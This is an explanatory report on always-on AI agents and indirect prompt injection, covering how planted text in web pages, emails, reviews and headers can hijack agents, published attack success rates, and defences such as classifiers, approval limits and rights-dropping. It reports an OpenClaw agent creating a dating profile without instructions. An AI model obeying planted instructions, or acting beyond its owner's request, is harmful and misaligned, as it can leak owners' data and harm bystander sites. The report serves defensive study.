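# Always-on AI agents and the security of the wider internet

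## What always-on agents are and what connects them to the rest of the internet

An always-on agent is an AI assistant that keeps working between conversations and can act online without a new request each time. Its owner is the person or organisation it acts for. An owner might ask the agent once to look for a flat, and the agent then checks listings for weeks and messages the owner when one fits. The agent reads websites and other online services, and on many of them it can also fill in forms, send enquiries and make payments. In this report, a site is any such website or service, whether or not the people who run it agreed to deal with agents.

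OpenClaw, the software that made always-on agents widely known, appeared in November 2025 as one programmer's project. By the end of September 2026, both Meta and OpenAI had released their own. These agents have brought two security problems. An agent can follow instructions in the text of a page it reads, and its subsequent actions affect sites that belong to other people.

### How a language model becomes an agent

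A language model takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a web page or send an email on its own, so software around the model does these things for it. Before each step, this software assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives: standing instructions, the owner's request, a list of available tools and a record of the work so far. The model then writes either an answer or a tool call, which is a request for the software to do something, such as open a page. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. This loop repeats until the model writes an answer instead of a tool call.

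*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop as a repeating sequence of thought, action and observation. For example, an owner might give an agent a budget and a list of requirements for a flat. The first context contains these, the standing instructions and the tools. The model writes a call to open a listings site, and the software opens the page and copies its text into the context. On the second pass, the model uses the listings to write a call to open the most promising one. On the third, the context includes the full description, which might include the landlord's request for enquiries by email. Whether the agent then sends that email or reports back to its owner depends on what the model writes next and what the software permits.

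The text of the page has steered the agent here, as it should, because the agent could not find anyone a flat without taking direction from what it reads. Some platforms have the model write a whole plan before its first action, and *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an option for OpenClaw. Even then, the results of each action come back as text.

### What keeps an agent running, and what it can reach

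Ordinary chatbots also run this loop when they search the web for an answer, but they stop once the answer is finished and wait for the user's next message. An always-on agent can start again without a new message.

One trigger for an always-on agent is the scheduled wake-up, a timer that starts the agent without a request from its owner. Meta's agent, Muse, runs timed jobs called "crons", the traditional computing term, as Tarek Sheasha, a vice-president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026). Another trigger is an incoming message. OpenClaw's gateway component holds open connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and other channels, and passes what arrives there into the agent's running sessions. OpenAI's agents, Dots, also look for work when nobody has given them any. During this "proactive research", as OpenAI calls it, the agent can read its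 owner's connected apps but not change anything in them, according to Riley (2026) in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*.

An agent continues its work across sessions by storing notes and reading them again later. Wang and colleagues separate three kinds of memory in OpenClaw. Working memory holds details of the task in progress. Short-term memory records recent conversations, commonly in a small database on the owner's machine. Long-term memory keeps preferences and accumulated knowledge, often in a database that the software can search by meaning as well as by exact words. In all three, the software saves text and later copies some of it back into the context, without changing the model itself. Jin and colleagues point out that because the notes can include material from pages and messages, a false statement or an outside instruction can outlast the session in which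 the agent read it.

A connected account is an online account that the owner has let the agent use, either by saving a login or by granting permission through the service. Email is usually the first. Muse also has ready-made connectors for Instagram, Facebook and systems in the owner's car or home, and Dots can reach more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins. With the owner's permission, a Dot can fill in website passwords stored in 1Password or ChatGPT's own password manager. US subscribers can also have it check out for them, though they still approve every purchase. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that Dots will soon have their own email addresses, so an owner can copy a Dot into an email thread and have it find a meeting time. Messages from the other people on that thread will then enter the agent's context.

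Connectors depend on some dealings between the platform and the site. Sheasha writes that Meta worked closely with each provider whose service it connected to Muse. A browser needs no such arrangement, and it lets an agent visit any public page and use any site where its owner has an account. The computer Muse runs on has a browser, and OpenClaw can control one. For most of the web, the browser is the connection that matters. The site's operator has signed no agreement and may not know that the visitor is a program. If the agent is signed in, it acts under the owner's name and with the owner's rights, so it can post or cancel anything the owner can.

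Agents can also use skills, which are add-on instructions, sometimes with code, for doing a particular task. In OpenClaw, a skill is a folder containing a file that explains in ordinary language what the skill is for, when to use it and how to proceed. The folder may also hold scripts, templates or reference documents. Owners can install skills that strangers have written and published on a marketplace called ClawHub. Meta writes skills for Muse's connectors, and Muse can develop more skills and new connectors for itself. A skill enters the agent's context like other text, but the agent is supposed to follow it.

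### OpenClaw, Muse and Dots

These three platforms (software or services that run always-on agents) work in much the same way internally, but they differ in where they run and who can intervene when an agent goes wrong.

OpenClaw is free and open source, and owners install it on a computer they control. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. The project then had several other names, one of which Steinberger dropped after trademark complaints from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It became OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. Two weeks later, Steinberger announced that he was moving to OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. OpenClaw has no language model of its own, so it sends each context to an outside model that the owner chooses, for instance one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or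 the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Interest in OpenClaw grew very fast. By 2 March 2026 it had 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks on GitHub, where programmers share code, and Wang and colleagues later put the stars above 330,000. A star is a bookmark and a fork is a copy of the code, so neither figure measures how many agents are running. The figures also don't count the services that Tencent and other Chinese companies have built on OpenClaw. In March 2026 the Chinese government responded to the boom by restricting the software at state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks, while several local governments announced measures to build an industry around it.

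One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned early on that people who cannot use a command line should not run the software. Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, made it much easier for those people to install. Nobody operates OpenClaw as a whole. The foundation publishes the code, and each owner decides which version to run, which accounts to connect and which safeguards to switch on, so a site with a complaint about an OpenClaw agent has to find its owner first.

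Meta released Muse in the US on 8 September 2026, after using it internally since early that year. Each owner gets a separate computer in Meta's cloud, where the agent keeps its files, runs scheduled jobs and starts helper agents for parts of a task. Most uses are free, and heavier users can pay for a subscription. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked* (2026) reports that Muse reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps within weeks. Chart rank, like GitHub stars, doesn't show how many agents are running.

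OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, which ran on the GPT-6 Astra model at launch. They too run on cloud computers, one for each agent, and the owner can see at any time what the agent is doing. At first a personal Dot required a ChatGPT Pro subscription, which starts at $100 a month. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to its $20-a-month Plus plan worldwide. In the same announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, it extended them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland and switched them on by default for companies on the Enterprise plan. The Enterprise change may matter as much as the price, because it gives agents to employees who never sought one. OpenAI has also previewed specialist agents that a company owns and sets up, with their own identity and credentials, for a single job such as processing invoices.

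Meta and OpenAI run these computers themselves, so they can change the safeguards for every agent at once or stop an agent that misbehaves. They have also made always-on agents accessible to people who aren't enthusiasts, and the typical owner in December 2026 can use one without ever having seen a configuration file.

### Planted instructions

A planted instruction is text that somebody places in a page, message or file so that an agent will obey it. Security researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection. It is indirect because the attacker leaves the text where the agent will come across it instead of talking to the agent. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent whose owner wants a summary of a web page. Hidden text on the page directs the agent to disclose what else is in its context or to pursue a different goal. If the model treats that text as part of its task, the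 agent becomes a hijacked agent, one that follows a planted instruction against its owner's wishes. Sheasha writes that an agent of this kind "will sometimes be attacked via the data it reads", and that Meta designed Muse on that assumption.

### Four parties with different interests

An agent's owner wants errands done with as few interruptions as possible, but also wants to keep control of the inbox and the bank account. These wishes conflict because each request for approval protects the owner a little but makes the agent less useful.

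The company behind a platform wants people to use its agents, and wants to avoid incidents that would make them stop. Its other interests depend partly on how it makes money. OpenAI charges a subscription for Dots, whereas Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of an article in the newsletter Platformer. A company that earns money whenever its agent buys something has a reason to want few obstacles to agents' purchases. OpenClaw's foundation doesn't take a cut of transactions or have a fleet of agents to supervise.

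The attacker wants to use an agent that belongs to somebody else. Jin and colleagues sort attackers' aims into three groups: redirecting the agent to a task of the attacker's choosing, extracting private data such as passwords or conversations, and causing destruction, for example by deleting files. To attempt any of these, the attacker may only need to control a web page, an email or a skill that the agent is likely to read, and needs no access to the owner's machine.

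A website can be on either end of an attack. Its comment section or product reviews may carry an attacker's text to visiting agents without the operator's knowledge, and a hijacked agent may then do its damage on a second, uninvolved site. Even a well-behaved agent can cost a site money. In one of OpenAI's examples, a Dot finds a recently bought television on sale for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the owner approves, starts a refund request. The shop did promise to match prices, but it presumably expected few customers to keep checking after they had bought. The same shop may welcome an agent that arrives to buy a television, so a blanket policy of admitting or blocking agents would serve it poorly.

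### Two separate risks

Agents can harm sites and people when an attacker manipulates them through something they read, but they can also do harm without being manipulated. The first risk grows with the amount of untrusted text that agents read and the power of the accounts they hold. Jin and colleagues draw on a related distinction from earlier research, between threats to the agent and threats through the agent, and argue that as agents gain autonomy they change from targets of attack into means of attack. An agent that follows a planted instruction is first a target and then a means of attack.

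The second risk requires only a loosely worded request or a model that misjudges what the request allows. In February 2026, Jack Luo, a computer science student, told reporters about an OpenClaw agent that Luo had set up to explore what it could do. The agent had created a profile for Luo on an experimental dating site and was screening possible matches, without explicit instructions to do so. No attacker was involved, so a model that perfectly resisted planted instructions could have done the same.

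Even harmless requests can burden a website when enough agents make them. If 10,000 owners each asked their agents to check the same property site every hour, the site would receive 240,000 automated visits a day.

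## How text on a page turns into an action by an agent

Suppose an owner asks an always-on agent to compare hotels in Lisbon for three nights in May, at no more than €150 a night, and to book the best one. The agent opens several hotels' pages, and on one of them somebody has planted an instruction in a guest review. Whether the instruction affects the booking depends on what happens at six stages between the request and the reservation.

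### From the request to the reservation

The owner sets the agent's task by wording the request and choosing which accounts the agent may use. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) advises owners to make specific requests, because hidden text can more easily mislead an agent given a broad one, such as going through the inbox and taking any action that seems necessary. For holiday research, OpenAI suggests a browser mode that gives the agent no access to the owner's logins. An owner who asks only for a comparison and withholds the logins removes most of what a planted instruction could use. But this advice suits always-on agents poorly, because people get them so they don't have to spell out each errand.

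Next, the model writes a tool call to open a hotel's page, and the platform's software fetches it. The page includes guests' reviews, so it can contain text from a stranger even if the owner trusts the hotel. The platform can refuse to open some pages or ask the owner first, as OpenAI does for certain links in ChatGPT. The site's operator can also delete the review before any agent opens the page.

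The software then converts the page into plain text or a screenshot for the model. Plain text may include words the page hides from human visitors. A screenshot leaves out most of this hidden text, but the model can still read any visible words, including an instruction planted in a review. The software can remove hidden text at this stage, and a separate classifier can check the rest for planted instructions. Google retrains its classifiers on newly discovered attacks and artificial variants of them, according to *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026).

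The software adds the converted page, including the review, to the context alongside the owner's instructions. It can put markers around the page to label it as outside material.

The model writes its next step from all this text. Normally that is a call to open another hotel's page or, once it has compared the hotels, to fill in a booking form. If the model follows the review instead, it might write a call to book that hotel at €400 a night. The main protection is training. OpenAI trains its models to put instructions from trusted parties ahead of those in outside material, and it uses another model to find attacks that still work. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the procedure for the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacking model drafts a planted instruction and sends it to a simulator, which returns the reasoning and actions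 the target agent would produce in response. The attacking model revises the draft and repeats the cycle several times. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the attacks that succeeded.

Finally, the software carries out the call. Until then, a hijacked agent has produced only text, and the software can still block the booking whatever the model wrote. Dots, for example, need the owner's approval for every purchase. Google's fixed rules cover user confirmation, cleaning web addresses and how an agent may chain tools together. If nothing blocks the call, the browser submits the form with the owner's login. The hotel's site receives a reservation from a known customer, with no trace of the review that caused it, so it can apply only its usual customer checks.

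Limits on logins, page visits and purchases work regardless of how the review is worded. Classifiers, markers and training help only if they separate a planted instruction from the text around it, which is difficult because of how language models work.

### Why models have no firm boundary between data and instructions

Programmers have solved a similar problem before. Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. Suppose a hotel's site lets staff look up a booking by surname, and builds each query by pasting the surname into a command. Anyone who can type SQL into the surname box can then make the database run it, perhaps to read or alter every booking. Programmers prevent this attack, called SQL injection, by using a parameterised query, in which they give the database a command with a gap in it and supply the surname separately. The database then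 treats the surname as a value, whatever characters it contains.

Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, as David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in the centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database handles commands and values differently, but a language model receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from all of them. The owner's request, the guest's review and any markers that the software puts around the page all arrive as tokens. Training can make the model much more likely to act on the request than on the review, but it can't make obeying the review impossible, whereas a parameterised query prevents the database from running the surname as a command.

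David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. If an applicant hides a sentence in a CV instructing the model to approve it, the model may comply, even though the designer meant the CV only as material to assess. David C accepts that detectors, markers and training reduce the risk, and Microsoft found that marking outside material makes attacks harder. But these methods all add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't contain one, so David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate these attacks the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

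David C thinks a better comparison is with what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program with extensive rights that someone with fewer rights tricks into using for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". Their designers should therefore assume that confusion will happen and plan for the damage. In the worst case, that damage is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to all of the agent's tools.

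David C likes a simple rule that came out of an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes someone's text, its rights should drop to that person's. The reviewer has no right to book a room in the owner's name, so an agent reading the review shouldn't have that right either. The rule is awkward for the Lisbon errand, in which the agent has to read strangers' pages and then book. A platform could split the job between one process that reads the pages and passes on only prices and ratings, and another that makes the booking. The text of the review would never reach the second process, though a false price could still mislead it.

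Most website developers were slow to adopt the fix for SQL injection. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many sites already relied on SQL, and better defaults made them rare only after years of breaches. David C warns that the same could happen as companies add language models to most of their software, this time without a complete fix.

### Attacks that look like ordinary correspondence

In early attacks, somebody could add direct orders for visiting agents to a Wikipedia article, and models would often follow them, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). Models then became better at ignoring such orders. By March 2026, OpenAI had found that the most effective real attacks increasingly resembled social engineering, the security term for manipulating people into giving something away. The attacker now makes the harmful action look like a reasonable part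 of the owner's request instead of trying to override that request.

OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It looked like a routine follow-up to a work meeting and listed the harmful request among ordinary tasks. In a test where the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails thoroughly, the attack worked half the time.

Some companies put a classifier between the agent and the outside world, an arrangement known as an AI firewall. OpenAI reports that these systems don't usually catch fully developed attacks of this kind. The email has no telltale phrase to search for. Recognising it as an attack would require knowing whether the meeting took place and whether the sender had a legitimate reason to ask. OpenAI compares this to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Lists of forbidden phrases do even worse because, as David C points out,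 an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

Blocking every instruction would not work either. A hotel's page may have a legitimate instruction for guests to email ahead if they will arrive after midnight, and an agent that ignored it could leave its owner locked out. That instruction has the same form as a planted one and differs only in purpose.

Filters are still useful against known attacks and crude copies of them, and OpenAI runs its own monitors because it can update them faster than it can retrain a model. But an agent's safety shouldn't depend on them. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can grant refunds. Some customers will lie successfully, so the employer's software caps the refunds any one customer can receive. The hotel agent's equivalent is a €450 limit on the whole booking, which applies however convincing the review is.

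OpenAI is more hopeful than David C about the models themselves, and expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human worker would. That would still be much weaker protection than parameterised queries give against SQL injection, and OpenAI also wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, warns owners about a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent send out the private data. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

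The Lisbon agent has all three if it can search its owner's email, read reviews and send enquiries to hotels. Email access is easy to remove, but outside communication is harder, because even opening a web page sends the site an address, which can contain data. When a request would send information from the conversation to a third party, OpenAI's Safe Url safeguard either shows the user that information for approval or blocks the request.

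The trifecta describes data theft well. In one of OpenAI's examples, an owner asks an agent to answer overnight emails, and one of the emails makes the agent send the owner's bank statements to an attacker. The trifecta is a poorer fit for attacks that harm the owner without giving the attacker private data. For example, OpenAI's automated attacker found an email that made the Atlas agent send a resignation letter to the owner's chief executive when the owner had asked for an out-of-office reply.

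A vending machine test is closer to the threat sites face. An agent called Vendy ran the machine in an OpenAI office, and the company set GPT-Red, a later automated attacker, against it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-Red got Vendy to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order. The cancellation harmed a bystander and didn't require anybody's secrets.

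An agent that can post, book or cancel on a site can harm that site without seeing any private documents. It needs only untrusted content and a way to act on the outside world. The trifecta rule allows this pair when private data is missing, so an owner could follow it by giving the agent a new account with nothing sensitive in it. That would protect the owner's secrets but not the hotel. Removing outside communication would protect the hotel too, if "communication" includes every form the agent can submit and not only its messages.

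OpenAI uses a broader method called source-sink analysis. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is any capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Sending data to a third party is a sink, and so can be using a tool, such as one that makes or cancels bookings. The method therefore covers harm to sites, but it takes more work because somebody has to list the sinks for each agent. Neither approach covers harm that agents cause when nobody has planted anything.

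### How often attacks succeed against current models

AI companies now publish attack success rates in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, indirect attacks succeeded about 75 times as often as direct ones. TechRepublic reports a success rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and an average of 3.77% for indirect attacks, which arrive in pages, files or messages. The related models GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna had indirect rates of 3.32% and 2.94%.

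GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots at their launch, did far better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Attacks therefore succeeded 0.21% of the time, about one-eighteenth as often as against the predecessor.

The cheaper GPT-6 models seem to be weaker at resisting indirect injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports scores of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna, crediting a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card. The card shows these results in a chart, and its text confirms only that both models improved substantially on their predecessors. Cross's numbers are provisional because the Luna score is hard to reconcile with that text: it implies an attack success rate of 4.20%, worse than the 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

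Another test in the card gives firmer evidence of a gap between GPT-6 Sol and Astra. OpenAI gave each model a browsing task in a simulated environment with a message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. In runs where the model found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the unauthorised action 52% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 11% and Astra never. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke failures, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. They do show that an owner who chooses a cheaper model, as OpenClaw's owners can, may also get less protection.

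The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark that measures the chance of at least one attack succeeding within a given number of attempts. The results allow a rough comparison between companies. OpenAI's version used 1,810 selected attacks on coding, computer use and other tools. The technology site The Decoder reports Anthropic's results for its Claude models.

| Model | Attack success rate within 15 attempts |
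|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

The Claude models did better, but the two companies may have tested with different safeguards and selected attacks differently, so small differences mean little. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the external benchmark. Anthropic has since replaced both models, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026).

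Opus 5 also had an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. That is an impressive result from a small test. If the scenarios were a random sample, an agent with a true failure rate of 1% would still pass all 129 about 27% of the time.

Google has published less detail. Gavish says that Google simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications with a defence switched on and then off, and that training has reduced how often attacks on Gemini succeed. He gives no rates, so Gemini can't go in the table.

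OpenAI also tested Dots as a complete product. In each of 100 runs, a Dot received 500 simulated emails, of which 166 were attacks by GPT-Red. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In a separate test, GPT-Red revised its emails in response to the agent's behaviour and failed in all 2,638 attempts. At Astra's general rate of 0.21%, about 35 of the 16,600 emails would have worked. The rules for when Dots ask their owners may explain the difference, or the emails may have been weaker than the attacks in the general test. A third of the mail was hostile, which may also have made the attacks easier to spot than a single one in a normal inbox.

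Human testers found weaknesses in Dots. OpenAI tightened its confirmation rules in response, but says it is still working on known vulnerabilities. Attacks on these typically needed a lot of preparation, along with very permissive requests from the owner or advanced techniques across several services.

Experience outside the companies also suggests that attacks have become harder. Willison describes a challenge in which people tried 6,000 times to extract a secret by email from an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, and every attempt failed. Willison still advises against using such an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

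### Repeated exposure

An always-on agent may meet many planted instructions over its lifetime, so a low rate for a single attack can still add up. Let *p* be the attack success rate and *n* the number of planted instructions the agent meets. The chance of resisting one is 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance of resisting all of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

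1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For GPT-5.6 Sol, *p* is 0.0377, so the chance of at least one success in 18 attempts is 1 − 0.9623^18, or 49.9%. For GPT-6 Astra, *p* is 0.0021, so the chance after 18 attempts is only 3.7%, and reaching even odds takes about 330. Each attempt is one planted instruction, not one page, so the time it takes to reach these counts depends on how common planted instructions are on the web.

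Measurements of older models show how far the formula can be off. Gray Swan's attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula then predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The error is larger for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. VentureBeat reports a rate of 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, a level the formula predicts after eight. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so one model's *p* can differ between environments.

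The formula is wrong because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Imagine 100 test scenarios in which attacks succeed 37.7% of the time in ten and never in the other ninety. The average is 3.77%, the same as for GPT-5.6 Sol. After 18 attempts in each scenario, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded in all ten vulnerable ones and in none of the rest. The overall rate is then about 10%, but the formula gives 50%. An agent that checks the same hotel page every morning also doesn't face an independent attack each day, and its memory can carry text from one session into the next.

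Attackers who learn from their failures can also succeed more often than the formula predicts. OpenAI's automated attackers work this way, and they are stronger than most people who plant text on web pages. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. The earlier attacker OpenAI built for Atlas could also read the target's private reasoning, which outsiders never see. Success rates from such tests probably overstate how often a crude instruction in a hotel review would work.

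It may be too low for a new technique. One of GPT-Red's methods succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, and OpenAI brought the success rate below 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol only after training on GPT-Red's attacks. An agent could fail on the first attempt if it encounters an equally effective method before its developer does.

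## How many web pages already carry instructions for agents

An agent will encounter a planted instruction sooner if more of the pages it reads contain one. The most thorough count so far is *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

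An agent that read 50 random pages a day would come across one of these pages about once every seven years. At that rate, it would take more than 2,000 years to reach the 330 attempts that give a 50% chance of hijacking GPT-6 Astra. But agents don't choose pages at random, and millions of agents can together encounter these pages thousands of times a day.

### How the researchers counted

The addresses came from the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and covered 24.8 million hosts. A host is the server name in a web address, and a large site may have several. Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases known from earlier prompt injections and checked the matches by hand, except for those in response headers, which they accepted by rule. Response headers are lines of technical information that a server sends before a page and that browsers don't display.

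Khodayari and colleagues treat their total as a minimum because their search missed some instructions. It looked for known kinds of wording, so it could overlook disguised instructions and those in other languages, and it couldn't read text inside images. Common Crawl also has few pages that require a login. A malicious site could also show its instruction only to AI agents and send Common Crawl a harmless page. Some sites already sort their visitors in a way that would allow this. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, found 139 sites with a header showing whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot.

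The figure of eight pages per million is too high for many agents, though. The study's figures imply that at least four in ten of the affected Common Crawl pages had an instruction only in a header. Andrews points out that a header reaches the model only if the agent's page-fetching tool passes it on. An agent whose software copies only the page's text would encounter at most 4.4 affected pages per million.

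Andrews's newer count covers headers from 217 million responses in the September 2026 crawl. Headers from 7,959 sites addressed AI systems, but nearly all of these sites only pointed to another resource, such as a file that describes the site for language models. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those sent pranks. Andrews works for Signals Corps, which sells security software for agents and so had no commercial reason to play the problem down.

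All 9,676 affected pages are on 285 hosts, or one host in 87,000, with an average of 34 affected pages each. Most agents will never visit any of these hosts, but an agent that regularly visits one could read the same text each time.

Instructions were rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains and most common on those ranked between 100,000th and one millionth. Job boards and shops had elevated rates even near the top of the ranking, while banking and air travel sites had low rates. An agent sent to look for work or bargains therefore probably encounters more planted instructions than one sent to check a bank balance.

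### Who plants the instructions, and why

Site operators wrote 80.6% of the instructions in the Common Crawl pages, while site users wrote only 1.8%. Most of the rest was in material that third parties published on a platform. The guest review in the Lisbon example is therefore unusual, at least among pages that Common Crawl can reach. Moderating comments and reviews would remove few of these instructions, because most are on pages whose operators want them there.

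To study the instructions themselves, Khodayari and colleagues added pages found through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. This larger collection has 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. The researchers sorted the instructions by apparent aim and assigned some of them more than one.

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
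| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override earlier instructions, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

Most of the disruptive instructions are meant to produce nonsense, such as random text or one word repeated millions of times. Only 157 are meant to make an agent run a destructive command, such as deleting a database. Site operators wrote many of the others to keep AI systems away from their pages. These instructions usually target crawlers that collect text and search engines that summarise it, and few target assistants doing tasks for their owners.

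Human visitors can't see about 87% of these instructions. Around 70% are in places that a browser never displays, such as headers, code comments and data meant for search engines. When the text is part of the ordinary page, its author has usually hidden it through colour, size or position. The researchers opened the pages in January 2026 and could see only 236 of the instructions.

Many of the instructions had been online for at least a year. Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of the affected Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive and found an instruction in 93.1% of the copies from three months earlier, 77.3% from six months earlier and 65.8% from a year earlier. However, this method starts from pages that still had an instruction in October 2025, so it leaves out pages whose operators had already removed one. The visits in January 2026 suggest faster turnover, since about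 a third of the instructions in ordinary page text had gone by then, for example because a listing had closed or a form had changed.

The wording is repetitive. The researchers grouped near-identical instructions into 363 templates, and 54 of these account for 95% of the collection. The most common template occurs 3,504 times. A filter that recognised those 54 would catch nearly everything the researchers found, but it might do much worse on the web as a whole, because a search for known phrases mostly finds instructions that resemble one another.

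### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether models follow the instructions. They randomly sampled 100 differently worded instructions, took a page containing each one, and asked 13 models to summarise every page. Each model received each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials. The researchers read every answer and counted a trial as compliance if the model followed the planted instruction instead of the request for a summary.

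| Form of the page | Compliance | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page, with its structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models were the most vulnerable and complied with 8% of the instructions in plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. The researchers think HTML code and snapshots help because they contain clues that somebody has hidden the text. Reducing a page to plain text removes these clues, so the instruction looks like any other sentence.

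Some of the low compliance rates are less reassuring than they look, because HTML code and full responses were often too long for a model to take in, and it produced no usable answer. Still, excluding the failed runs raises compliance with HTML code only to about 1.4%. Snapshots had the same 1.1% rate with few failures, which is better evidence that keeping a page's structure helps.

The two closed models, whose developers don't publish them for others to run, flagged the planted text in 25.1% of trials, while the small models flagged it in 4.8%. In six cases, a model flagged the instruction but followed it anyway, for instance by switching to German.

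These results are hard to apply to Muse or Dots. The two closed models were GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, which together complied in five of 800 trials. The researchers tested no Claude or Gemini model, and GPT-6 Astra came out later. The results are more relevant to OpenClaw, whose owners can choose open models such as the DeepSeek version tested.

The task was also much simpler than an always-on agent's work. A model that followed an instruction could only spoil a summary, because it had no accounts or tools. The sample gave each wording equal weight, even though one may be on thousands of pages and another on a single page. If models follow the common wordings less often than the rare ones, agents on the real web would follow such instructions less often than the test suggests.

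A user's request can affect whether an agent follows a site's instructions as much as the choice of model does. Andrews describes tests in which three Claude models, running in the coding agent Claude Code, found instructions in headers and ignored them by default. When the user asked them to follow the site's directions, they obeyed in seven of nine runs.

### Signs of criminal use

*AI threats in the wild* (Brunner, Liu and Pande, April 2026) describes a similar search by Google's threat researchers. They also used Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots hold two to three billion pages. Searching for typical phrases mostly turned up research papers and articles about prompt injection, so they used Gemini to flag passages that seemed out of place, then checked the results by hand. The remaining passages were largely pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion and attempts to deter agents.

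A small group of the instructions were malicious, meant to steal data or destroy files. Brunner, Liu and Pande thought that most of these came from individuals who were experimenting or joking, and they saw few of the advanced techniques that security researchers published in 2025. But the malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace at which it would triple in a year.

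Google reported the 32% increase without the counts behind it, so the absolute rise may be small. Khodayari and colleagues found about 170 instructions of these two kinds in their whole collection. If Google started from a similar number, the increase would be about 55 instructions among billions of pages.

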